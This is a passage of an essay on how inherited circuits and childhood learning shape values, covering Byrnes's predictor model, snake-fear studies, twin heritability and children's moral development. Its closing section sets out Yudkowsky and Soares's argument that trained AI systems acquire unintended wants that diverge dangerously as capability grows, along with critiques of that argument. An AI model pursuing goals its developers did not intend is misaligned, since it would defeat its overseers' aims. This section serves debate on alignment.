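If genes determine roughly where the brain will represent faces or words, they could also direct a few nerve fibres from that region to a reward circuit, and learning could then determine which fibres matter. But this works only for categories broad enough to have their own region. A person's concept of death would share its few square centimetres of cortex with thousands of other concepts, so specifying that area would not be enough to attach a fear to death in particular.

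### Byrnes's predictors

Byrnes gives the most detailed account of how inherited circuits could respond to learned thoughts. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly innate "steering" part, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he describes a person's knowledge as a huge data structure without labels. Some state of that structure represents someone insulting you, and something must make that state trigger the right inborn reaction. He calls this a symbol-grounding problem, and it is the access problem stated in terms of the brain.

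His solution begins with inborn detectors in the steering part. One of them responds to small, dark, scuttling things. It works without any knowledge of spiders, though it also reacts to centipedes and misses a venomous spider that keeps still. When it fires, the heart speeds up and attention shifts to whatever triggered it.

The learning part also contains *predictors*, which receive signals from many learned concepts and try to guess what the steering part is about to do. After each guess, the steering part's actual reaction corrects them. An example with invented numbers shows how this singles out a concept. Suppose that a predictor adds up one weight for each concept that is active, that all the weights start at 0, and that after each event it adjusts the active weights by

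0.2 × (actual reaction − predicted reaction)

You see a spider on a watering can in a shed, and the inborn reaction has a strength of 1. The weights for "spider", "watering can" and "shed" all rise to 0.2. Over the next year you see ten watering cans without spiders, which lowers the weight for "watering can" to about 0.02, and ten spiders in other places, which raises the weight for "spider" to about 0.91. If a friend then tells you there is a spider on your collar, the concept alone produces nearly the whole reaction, even though you haven't seen it.

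The genes specified a detector, a reaction and a learning rule. The brain used the rule to locate the concept of a spider, so the genes did not need to specify where it would be. Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for reactions as different as goosebumps and crying. He explains laughter the same way. An inborn circuit detects a hint of danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as a parent tickling a baby, and a predictor later extends the reaction to jokes and awkward remarks.

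### From prediction to sympathy

Spiders are fairly easy because an inborn detector can see them. Another person's feelings are harder, since nobody has a sense organ for them. Byrnes's answer is that the brain reuses what it has learned about its own feelings. Suppose that a friend shuts her hand in a car door:

1. In the past, when you were in pain and paying attention to it, your learned concept of pain was active at the same time as the steering part's pain signal. A predictor learned that they go together. Byrnes calls this an interoceptive concept finder.
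2. You have also learned that trapped fingers, wincing and crying out go with pain.
3. Seeing or hearing your friend triggers an inborn detector for other people. This sets off what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which for a fraction of a second directs attention to her and away from your own body.
4. Your concept of pain no longer has to match the state of your own body, so the sight of her wince can activate it. The predictor responds as it would to your own pain.
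5. Because the reflex is active, the steering part treats this response as information about the other person and makes it unpleasant for you.

The predictor must stop learning when the concept of pain is active but a person's own body sends no pain signal. Otherwise, it would gradually learn to ignore the concept. In Byrnes's account, the predictor learns only when a person is attending to their own body.

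The steering part also keeps track of whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and how much is at stake. In simplified form, the resulting reward is

reward = stakes × friendliness × apparent pleasure

If the stakes are 0.5, seeing a friend (friendliness +0.8) in pain (apparent pleasure −1) gives a reward of 0.5 × 0.8 × −1 = −0.4. If the person is an enemy (friendliness −0.8), the reward is +0.4, so the same circuit produces both compassion and spite. Byrnes adds that the reflex fires most strongly when someone looks at you or speaks to you, which is also when they are likely to be thinking about you. The pleasure you detect then is mostly pleasure about you, so the circuit would also make people want others to like and admire them.

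Byrnes acknowledges that people sometimes avoid the unpleasant signal by not thinking about their suffering friends, for example when people who work with trauma victims burn out. But he says people have limited control over what they believe. The brain builds its model of the world by learning to predict, so someone who can see that a friend is miserable cannot simply decide to believe otherwise.

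The evidence gets weaker with each step. Inborn detectors certainly exist. Mice freeze or flee when a dark shape grows overhead, as a diving hawk would appear to. Animals can also learn to anticipate an inborn reaction, as when a dog trembles at the vet's door. The Asterisk essay adds that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own part of the fly's learning centre, as one might expect if a brain trained many separate predictors.

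Songbirds provide the best evidence that a reward signal can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the remembered song. No gene could specify a particular tutor's song. But the bird probably stores this memory in circuits that evolved for song, so genes could specify in advance where to connect the reward. They could not do this in the same way for the concept of a friend, which has no circuits reserved for it.

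There is little direct evidence for the later steps, which would produce sympathy. Rats will selectively free trapped companions they are friendly with, but Byrnes admits that they might simply like the sound of a contented squeak. Nobody has identified an interoceptive concept finder or the gate that would mark a feeling as someone else's. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors but calls the particular social circuits speculative. He suggests neuroscientists could look for the social attention reflex by finding the brainstem cells that detect faces and tracing where their signals go.

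### Fear of snakes

Fear of snakes is a useful test because many people have it and snakes threatened our ancestors for millions of years. In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that people are born prepared to learn some fears quickly. This would explain why phobias of snakes and heights are common, while phobias of electrical sockets and guns are rare.

In people, it is hard to separate an inborn tendency to fear snakes from the effect of stories about them. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) therefore used 22 laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake. Monkeys like these usually become afraid of snakes after watching a frightened monkey react to one. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an earlier experiment in which five out of six did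 so.

Cook and Mineka tested whether monkeys could learn to fear any object by watching another monkey's fear. They filmed two monkeys that were terrified of snakes and edited the tapes so that the same frightened behaviour seemed to be a reaction to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Each observer watched one version over 12 sessions. Afterwards, it could take a treat by reaching over an open box that contained the object. The monkeys that had seen the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those that had seen the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

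Monkeys seem to have an inborn readiness to connect snake-like things with fear in particular, though the tests used only a few objects. If they learned more about snakes only because they paid more attention to them, they should also have learned faster when snakes signalled food. But in a companion experiment, they learned about as quickly when the flowers on the screen signalled food as when the snakes did.

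Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed an evolved fear module centred on the amygdala, which reacts automatically to ancient threats and is largely outside conscious control. A fast route to the amygdala runs through the superior colliculus, a visual area of the brainstem, and the pulvinar, a relay station deep in the brain. According to *Testing the snake-detection hypothesis*, macaques that never had a chance to encounter a snake have cells in the pulvinar that respond faster and more strongly to pictures of snakes than to pictures of angry monkey faces, hands or geometrical shapes.

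This is direct evidence of a detector that does not depend on experience with snakes, but it does not show that the subcortical route accounts for the whole fear. *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?* (2023) reports that areas of the cortex also respond specifically to snakes and have many connections with the subcortical route.

Researchers disagree about how much fear of snakes is present before learning. *Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates* (2024) cites a study in which monkeys without experience of snakes tended to avoid models of them. The monkeys in Cook and Mineka's earlier work were not afraid at the outset, so laboratory monkeys may vary in how much they fear snakes before learning. Experience can also prevent the fear. According to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (2026),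 monkeys that first saw a calm monkey with a snake later learned little or no fear from a frightened one.

Human babies seem to notice snakes before they fear them. Bertels, Bourguignon and colleagues (2020), in *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain*, found a distinct brain response to pictures of snakes. *What determines the neural response to snakes in the infant brain?* (2023) found that the response occurs without colour and concluded that it depends on the coiled shape. In *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* (2021), babies of 7 to 15 months prodded jars with a snakeskin pattern but showed no fear of them. Other researchers have seen fear of live snakes from about the age of two.

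This fits Turner's argument well. The genes seem to supply a detector for a shape and a readiness to connect that shape with fear, but not a fear of the learned category "snake", which includes harmless species and excludes a coiled hose. In Byrnes's account, a predictor would later extend the reaction to the word "snake" and to rustling grass. Snake fear is an easy case because snakes have a recognizable shape. A harder test would be a strong, specific reaction to a danger that has no typical appearance, in animals that had never met it.

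### What the heritability of values shows

Human values are partly heritable, and some critics think this refutes Turner. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Researchers often estimate it by comparing twins, because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. The simplest estimate is

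heritability = 2 × (similarity of identical twins − similarity of fraternal twins)

If the political views of identical twins correlate at 0.60 and those of fraternal twins at 0.35, the estimated heritability is 0.50. This estimate assumes that families do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the result.

In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 publications covering 17,804 traits and about 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Political, religious and moral attitudes are also mildly or moderately heritable, and growing up in the same household usually makes less difference than people expect.

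These results refute the idea that everyone is born with the same drives and that upbringing accounts for all the differences. But Turner's argument concerns how genes influence values, and heritability doesn't show how that influence works. Liking basketball could be heritable because tall people do well at it, even if no gene were connected to the concept of basketball. Heritability can also miss inborn traits. If everyone had the same inborn fear of death, its heritability would be zero because there would be no differences to explain.

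A better argument is that genetic influence on many traits increases with age. If genes only set up a few basic rewards before birth and experience did the rest, one might expect that influence to fade as people grow up. Heritability estimates for intelligence rise from about 20 per cent in infancy to as much as 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found a similar rise for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven.

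Byrnes finds this unsurprising. A child whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing may grow up without ever hearing any. As an adult, that person meets more people and reads more, and so is more likely to encounter the ideas and come to like them. People with similar inborn rewards therefore tend to end up living and thinking in similar ways, but only after they have had time to encounter different people and ideas. Some inborn rewards also change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

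Another test would be to look for genetic variants that change how people think about one abstract thing, such as power, and affect nothing else. Finding them would suggest that genes can control a learned concept fairly precisely, whatever the mechanism. So far, geneticists have found that thousands of variants contribute to a typical psychological trait, each with a tiny effect, and that many of them affect several traits at once. This is what one would expect if genes mostly adjusted general settings such as curiosity, fearfulness and pleasure in company. But it is weak evidence, because height also depends on thousands of variants, and genes clearly direct the growth of bones.

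## How children come to hold moral and social values

A newborn cannot value fairness or honesty, because it does not yet know what a share or a lie is. It wants milk, warmth and company, and it turns towards faces. By the age of ten, the same child may give up a handful of sweets because another child would get only one. Psychologists have tested children at most ages in between, so we can ask when children grasp each idea and whether they start wanting to act on it at the same time.

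### What babies make of a helper

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed babies of 6 and 10 months a wooden shape with large eyes that tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. One shape pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down. Once the babies had watched this often enough to lose interest, an experimenter held out both shapes. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Other babies preferred a helper to a neutral shape, and a neutral shape to a hinderer.

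Kiley Hamlin argued in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013) that people are born with a moral core, which stays largely intact through life and limits what later experience can change. If she is right, one moral preference comes before almost everything else a child knows.

The climber also bounced when it reached the top, and babies like bouncing. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, and the babies chose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, pointed out that the climber's eyes did not stay pointed at the top of the hill in Scarf's version, so the babies may not have understood what it was trying to do. When the climber looked uphill, babies chose the helper wherever it bounced.

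Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the original result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin and used animated films, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reports the largest test, ManyBabies 4. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and kept the data from 567. Of those who saw a climber helped or hindered, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison where the shapes pushed a lifeless object, 55.9 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from half. With roughly 280 babies in each condition, chance would shift a percentage by only about six points either way, so the project would easily have detected a preference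 nearly as strong as the one found in 2007.

The project tested only the hill scene, and it used films. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) used a different story, in which a puppet drops a ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. Across three experiments, 141 babies watched over video calls, and they looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. When a puppet behaved out of character once after four consistent acts, only one of the planned analyses showed a preference. When the odd act came first, the babies showed no preference. Woo and colleagues add that meta-analyses, which pool many studies, find an overall preference for helpers even with the failures included. But small studies with a positive result are easier to publish, so I would give more weight to the single large study whose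 methods were fixed in advance. Some preference for helpers by the first birthday is plausible, but a strong one at six months now looks doubtful.

Babies seem to know quite a lot about how people treat one another. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen with surprise. They widened when a group rejected someone who behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone who behaved differently. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* tested whether babies who had seen one character help another expected it to help the same character again with a new problem, and concluded that babies treat helping as a sign that one character cares about the other. Both results concern what babies expect, and a baby could expect a group to reject someone who behaves differently without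 minding if it did.

### Attachment to a particular person

From about seven months, a frightened baby usually wants one or two particular people. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby called this bond *attachment* and took the idea partly from Lorenz's work on goslings. As in imprinting, the child inherits a need for protection and has to learn whom to go to for it. Psychologists assess the bond by having the caregiver leave the room briefly and return. A securely attached child goes to the caregiver for comfort, calms down and starts playing again.

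Romania's state institutions deprived children of a bond with a caregiver, which no researcher could ethically do in an experiment. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that the Bucharest institutions had 12 children to each caregiver. Researchers assessed 95 of these children and judged that only about 3 per cent had a fully formed attachment to anyone, compared with all 50 children they assessed from ordinary families.

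*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes the design of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001. The team recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from six institutions and drew names from a hat to decide which would move to specially trained foster families and which would stay. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families. At three and a half, about 49 per cent of the fostered children were securely attached, compared with about 18 per cent of those left in ordinary care and 65 per cent of those raised in their own families. Children placed before the age of two tended to do better.

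Severe neglect produces two kinds of disturbance. Some children do not seek comfort from anyone, and others will approach and go off with anyone. According to *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, the withdrawn behaviour lessened once the Bucharest children had better care, but the indiscriminate behaviour lessened more slowly. When the children were four and a half, the team had a stranger knock at the door and invite them to come along. More than 40 per cent of the children in ordinary care went, as did about a quarter of the fostered children and hardly any of the others. In the terms used for chicks, these children had a drive to approach people that had not settled on anyone.

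The gains from foster care lasted. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines nearly 20 years of assessments, and PsychiatryOnline reported that the fostered children had higher IQ scores and fewer psychiatric problems. MIMS's *Foster care improves well-being, IQ of children under institutional care* reports that the effect appeared by 30 months and hardly faded. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the difference was still present at age 16.

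Fewer of the measures concern values, and the closest is callousness, meaning a lack of guilt and of concern for others. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reviews studies of children in care, who score higher on callousness on average. Most of these studies cannot show whether care was the cause, because nobody measured the children beforehand. The Bucharest study avoided that problem by assigning children to foster care at random. At about 12, boys who had gone to foster families were less callous than boys who had not, and the difference seemed to depend on how well their caregivers responded to their distress. Girls showed no such effect.

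Because the children were chosen for foster care by lot, we can be fairly sure that it caused the differences. The figures may understate its benefit, since many of the children left in institutions later moved to families too. But a foster family also provides conversation, toys and attention, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the bond itself. The title of one of the project's papers, *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, suggests another route, in which neglect impairs a child's general ability to learn which things go together. Such a child would also find it harder to learn from praise.

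### Moral rules and the rules of a game

By 14 months, many children will pick up something an adult has dropped or open a cupboard for someone whose hands are full. Their idea of what counts as help depends on what they understand. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports four experiments in which infants and toddlers judged two helpers differently, in line with their growing understanding of how one action can be a means to another.

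In their third year, children begin to talk about rules. Elliot Turiel argued that they soon separate moral rules, such as not hitting, from conventions, such as sitting down to eat a snack. Researchers test this by asking children whether an act would be all right if there were no rule against it, if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another school. In 1981 Judith Smetana asked 44 children between two and a half and nearly five questions like these. The children judged moral offences to be more serious than breaches of convention, and more likely to be wrong even without a rule. A later study by Smetana and Braeges suggested that children of about two do not yet make the distinction, but develop it over the following year and a half. Larry Nucci found that most Amish children thought it would be fine to work on a Sunday if God had made no rule about it, but that hitting would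 still be wrong.

A child who reasons this way bases the rule against hitting on something other than the authority of whoever made it. Turiel's explanation is that children see the victim cry. Adults, however, do not always treat harmful acts, and only harmful acts, as wrong everywhere and at all times. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reported in 1993 that many poorer people in Brazil and the United States thought it wrong everywhere to clean a toilet with the national flag, although it hurt nobody. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found in 2007 that many people would excuse whipping a drunken sailor three hundred years ago, when it was legal, but not now.

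Children also defend rules that protect nobody. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) invented a game called daxing, in which the player uses a bat to push a block along a board into a gutter. An adult showed the game to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds, and treated tilting the board to make the block slide down as a mistake. A puppet then said he was going to dax, but tilted the board instead. For comparison, the adult sometimes presented both actions as equally good, and the puppet said only that he would show the child something before tilting the board.

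The three-year-olds objected much more when Max was getting the game wrong, saying things like "It does not go like this!" The two-year-olds rarely talked about how the game ought to go, but they also interfered more when he got it wrong, with orders such as "Take the stick!" In a second version, 24 three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks. Max then said either that he was joining the game or that he would rather build, and in both cases he built with the blocks in the ordinary way. The children protested more when he had said he was joining the game. They understood that the rule applied only inside the game. A simplified version gave similar results with two-year-olds.

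Children who had stepped in when Max made practical mistakes during the warm-up also protested more later, so some of the quiet ones may have been shy. *Young children's protest* argues that protest has more than one possible explanation. For example, a child may just dislike seeing a routine go wrong. According to *Developing an Understanding of Social Norms and Games* (2014), the rules that define a game are not social norms, so the experiments are weak evidence about how children come to accept norms. That objection seems too strong to me. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) stress that the children apply the rule to anybody who plays, which is at least an important part of what a norm is.

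Children also infer that people should do something because most people do it. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, describes a study in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a certain kind of music was common in a group. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it was not allowed. Adults do this too. People in 30 European countries rated acts such as paying cash to avoid tax as easier to justify when they believed the acts were common.

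### Refusing an unfair share

Sharing shows most clearly that a child can know a rule without caring much about it. In 2013 Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris gave stickers to children aged three to eight. Even the youngest said that they and others ought to share equally, but children did not do so until age seven or eight. The younger children correctly predicted that they would keep more for themselves, so a lack of willpower does not explain why they shared unequally.

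In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Peru, India, Senegal and Uganda. The children in each pair were of similar age and sat opposite each other, and one of them could accept or refuse a division of small treats. If that child refused, neither got anything. Some divisions were equal, with one treat each. In some pairs, the unequal divisions gave the decider one treat and the other child four, and in the remaining pairs they gave the decider four and the other child one. A child who refuses unequal divisions more often than equal ones is giving up treats to avoid inequality, one in the first case and four in the second.

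In all seven societies, children came to refuse the smaller share. This began between the ages of four and six in the United States and Canada, and at about ten among Maya children in Mexico. Children also came to refuse the larger share in only three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, and this began several years later.

Blake and colleagues suggest that children may refuse the smaller share, which leaves both children with nothing, to stop a rival getting ahead. This refusal may therefore have little to do with fairness. The Mexican children mostly knew each other and lived in a small, close community, which might have made them less competitive. Refusing the larger share is harder to explain without some rule of equality. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have encouraged such a rule, though Blake and colleagues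 have no direct evidence that they did. Children might also refuse the larger share to look good in front of a classmate. The study included no foragers or herders. It also stopped at age 15, so children in some of the societies studied may start refusing the larger share later.

Other work suggests that children begin with a rough version of the rule. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, five-year-olds reject unequal offers in a bargaining game but, unlike adults, do not consider the other player's intentions. They seem to think that fair means equal. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that children's sharing begins to differ between societies at around seven to ten. It also cites a German study in which children of six to nine were more likely to share when told to do what they thought they ought to do than when told to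 do as they wished. So at that age, children can know the norm without fully wanting to follow it.

### Payment, message or example

A theory of how children acquire values has to explain both how they learn what the rules are and why they come to care about them. Several of the rival theories are mainly about one of these questions.

The simplest explanation is that adults reward some behaviour and punish other behaviour, and the rewarded behaviour gains learned value. The reward can be social. Heyes cites brain-scan studies in which people rated faces or music and then heard whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food or money does. A child who finds approval rewarding could pick up most of the local norms this way. Children also sometimes exploit the reward, as the theory predicts. When the economist Joshua Gans gave his daughter sweets for helping her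 little brother use the toilet, she began giving him a great deal of water to drink.

Rewards can also weaken a motive. In 2008 Warneken and Tomasello gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped an adult, praised others, and gave a third group nothing. Later, when no toys were offered, the children who had received toys helped less than the others. If helping had simply gained value from being rewarded, they should have helped at least as much. Simple reinforcement also doesn't easily explain daxing, since nobody had rewarded the children for playing it properly.

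Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman and colleagues interpret praise differently, as a message about what the adult wants. Suppose a father gives +1 in praise for every toy his son puts in the box and −0.5 in scolding for every toy he takes out. A boy who wanted only to collect praise would put in the same toy and take it out repeatedly, gaining 0.5 each time. Ho and colleagues asked adults to train a simulated dog to follow a path, and the adults gave feedback with this kind of loophole. They largely went on giving the same feedback even when the dog exploited it, because they were telling the dog which steps were right and assumed that it would understand. The experiments are good evidence about teachers but weaker evidence about children, who have to work out what the teacher means. Gans's daughter, for example, evidently treated her sweets as rewards to collect.

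The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues explain how children could infer what a rule covers from a few examples. A boy whose mother tells him off for leaving his own toys on the floor might infer a narrow rule, "don't leave your toys out", or a broad one, "don't let there be toys on the floor", which would also oblige him to pick up his sister's. Suppose that five kinds of situation break the narrow rule, and that those five and ten more break the broad one. If his mother's examples are a random sample of the situations that break her rule, each example about his own toys has a probability of 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/15 under the broad one. Each such example therefore triples the odds in favour of the narrow rule, and three examples multiply them by 27. Even if he began by thinking the broad rule ten times as likely, he should now favour the narrow one by 2.7 to 1.

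This would explain why people tend to think moral rules are more about what a person does than what a person lets happen. Nichols and colleagues examined records of parents talking to small children and found that almost all the prohibitions were about the child's own actions. As Heyes notes, the theory assumes that children already have concepts such as agent, intention and cause. It also doesn't explain what motivates children to follow the rules. A child could infer a rule perfectly and still ignore it, as the three-year-olds with the stickers did.

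### Wanting to follow the rule

Grazyna Kochanska mainly studies children's motives for following rules. In her studies, a mother tells her toddler not to touch a shelf of attractive toys, and later leaves the room. Some toddlers obey only with constant reminders. Others follow the request as if it were their own idea, and these are more likely to leave the toys alone when nobody is watching. They also tend to have a warm relationship with their mothers, in which each responds readily to the other. Kochanska argues that a child in such a relationship wants to cooperate, and so adopts the parent's rules willingly.

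The effect of parenting also seems to depend on a child's temperament. In a 1997 study, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers, presumably because a mild reprimand was enough for them. It predicted little in fearless toddlers, for whom a secure attachment and a responsive mother mattered more. A single theory of reward and punishment would not predict this difference without further assumptions. These findings are mostly correlations, however, and could arise because easy children make it easier for mothers to be warm, or because mothers and children share genes. Random assignment in the Bucharest study rules out both explanations for the effects of foster care as a whole. Its result for callousness in boys fits Kochanska's account, but concerns only one trait in half of the children.

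Other theorists think that people inherit mechanisms that help them learn and follow norms in particular. In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that everyone is born with one mechanism that detects and stores the rules of the local culture and another that makes people want to obey them and punish those who do not. Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, argues that such a psychology evolved because, once groups had norms and punished offenders, people who learned norms quickly and followed them readily left more descendants. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, similarly argues that children have innate ways of learning from emotion that let them take up the values of their culture quickly. On all these views, genes do not specify the content of the rules, so children have to learn it, much as a wasp has to learn where its nest is.

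Heyes thinks the usual evidence does not support a special mechanism. All societies have norms, but they also face similar problems and might find similar solutions. Norms are important, but so is reading, which is too recent for people to have evolved a special mechanism for it. Children learn norms early, but adults constantly reveal their attitudes through tone of voice and passing remarks, so children may have plenty to learn from. People sometimes pay to punish a stranger who has cheated somebody else, but mostly in laboratory games with an experimenter watching, and rarely in everyday life. People also sometimes confuse what is common with what is right, which a mechanism built for norms should not do.

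Heyes argues instead that children inherit general abilities, such as learning from reward, and develop the more deliberate part of normative thinking through conversation and reasoning with others. The decisive test would be whether children understand something about norms before their surroundings have given them enough information to learn it. Heyes proposes this test, but researchers on both sides have mostly failed to address each other's arguments. I find the case against a separate norm mechanism fairly persuasive, but it doesn't rule out an inherited pleasure in approval and company, which the reward theory and Kochanska's both need in some form.

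Cushman's 2013 theory distinguishes values attached to actions from values attached to outcomes. A girl whose parents scold her for hitting her brother might come to feel bad about the act of hitting, or about her brother being hurt, an outcome she has to predict. If she dislikes the outcome, she should also avoid new ways of hurting him, such as a lie that gets him punished. A dislike of the action itself should make her reluctant to hit even when it is harmless.

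Adults shrink from actions that look violent even when they know the actions are harmless. In 2012 Cushman and colleagues asked people to carry out pretend violence, such as hitting an experimenter's false leg with a hammer. The participants knew nobody could get hurt, yet their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched somebody else do it or made a similar movement with no violent meaning. This resembles the behavior of an overtrained rat, which keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Most people also care about outcomes, so the theory allows one person to value both actions and outcomes. Researchers have done much less work on how these two kinds of value develop in children.

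### When the child's ideas change

De Blanc's artificial agent faces a problem when it learns that the things its goal refers to do not exist. Children repeatedly revise their ideas of what exists, yet they usually keep their values, though they often come to apply them to something different.

Jean Piaget found that young children tend to think it naughtier to break fifteen cups by accident than one cup while stealing jam, while older children say the reverse. Between about four and eight, children shift from judging the damage to judging the intention, and a growing understanding of other minds seems to be part of the reason. In 2011 Melanie Killen and colleagues told children about a pupil who, while tidying up, throws away a paper bag without knowing that it contains a classmate's cake. Children who could not yet follow what the pupil mistakenly believed were more likely to think the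 pupil had meant harm. As children grow older, their idea of who has harmed someone on purpose may change without any change in their disapproval of doing so.

Meat brings two of children's existing values into conflict. Many children like both sausages and pigs, and do not know that sausages are made from pigs. In a 2021 study by Erin Hahn and colleagues, around two in five American children aged four to seven thought that foods such as bacon and hot dogs came from plants. Most also said that people could not eat cows and pigs. When children learn the truth, they have to put one value above the other or find a distinction that lets them keep both.

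A few children give up meat. Karen Hussar and Paul Harris interviewed 16 children aged six to ten who had become vegetarian in meat-eating families, and the children explained that they did not want animals to suffer. They did not generally condemn other people for eating meat, so they treated their choice more as a personal commitment than as a rule like the one against hitting. Most children keep eating meat, and their view of the animals may change instead. In a British study published in 2022, children aged 9 to 11 thought farm animals deserved better treatment than adults thought they did, and were less willing to accept eating them. The study compared different people at different ages, so some of the gap could be generational. But in an experiment by Brock Bastian and colleagues, adults who were about to eat meat attributed less of a mind to the animal it came from than other adults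 did, which is consistent with people adjusting their beliefs to justify eating meat.

Children take years to understand death. They have to learn that it is permanent, that it happens to everyone, that the body stops working, and what causes it. Most have learned this by between about five and seven. Virginia Slaughter and Maya Griffiths tested 90 children between four and eight and found that those who understood death better feared it less, after allowing for age and general anxiety. A child who thinks the dead are still awake in the ground has more to fear. The finding is a correlation, and frightened children may avoid learning about death. But in an earlier study, Slaughter and a colleague found that teaching preschoolers how the body works improved their understanding of death, so an experiment could test whether such teaching also reduces fear.

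Children can learn that death stops the body and still believe that the dead think and feel. Paul Harris and Marta Giménez told children of about 7 and 11 in Madrid two stories about a grandparent's death, one involving a doctor and the other a priest. The children more often said that thoughts and feelings continued after death when the story involved the priest, and the older children said so more than the younger ones, although they knew more biology. A girl of 11 may therefore know that her grandmother's body has stopped working and still want to behave well in case her grandmother can see her.

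## Which part of AI training resembles evolution, and which resembles childhood

AI safety researchers disagree about whether training an AI is more like natural selection or more like a childhood. Which comparison they accept affects how worried they are, because natural selection produced people who mostly do not care about spreading their genes, while children often grow up to share many of their parents' values.

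### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky included the argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then built a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, around it. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains, they were answering the natural thought that developers who keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way will end up with friendly AIs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

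1. For a very long time, natural selection favoured genes according to one criterion, their effect on reproduction.
2. The minds that resulted do not pursue that criterion. People want sweet food, sex, friends and other things that used to go along with it.
3. The difference did little harm while people's surroundings stayed much the same. Once people could make sucralose and contraceptives, it became large.
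4. Training an AI is like natural selection, because it also makes blind changes inside a system until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody designs or fully understands the result.
5. An AI trained for one thing will therefore probably want other things, and its developers cannot predict which.
6. A much more capable AI will have options that it never had in training, so the difference between what it wants and what its developers intended will become large too.

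On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares illustrated the third step with Oreos and fast food, which appeal to tastes that once led people to eat healthily.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals for anyone to fail to share. But it also repairs the argument by treating fitness as a loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce. The steps above need only this weaker reading. Writers also disagree about whether people pursue fitness, though few think that most people consciously aim at it.

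The philosopher Will MacAskill has criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book for basing its pessimism on the comparison between evolution and AI training. A reader who defended the book replied that the comparison supports only a modest conclusion, that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. On this reading, the pessimism also requires that some of the resulting problems be hard to notice and fix, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built other AIs. The reading is fair, since Yudkowsky and Soares say the situation would be different if every problem showed up early and had an easy solution.

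The sixth step also depends on what kind of AI people build. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that alien motivations are a real concern. The concern is greatest for an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, because even a small flaw in its goals matters a great deal. Carlsmith thinks developers do not need to build such an AI, so he is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate ability.

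### What corresponds to what

Yudkowsky and Soares compare evolution to a training run and a person to the trained model. Training mostly uses *gradient descent* to adjust the network's weights, which are the numbers that set the strength of its connections. This method calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have given a better result, then moves all the weights a little in the better direction.

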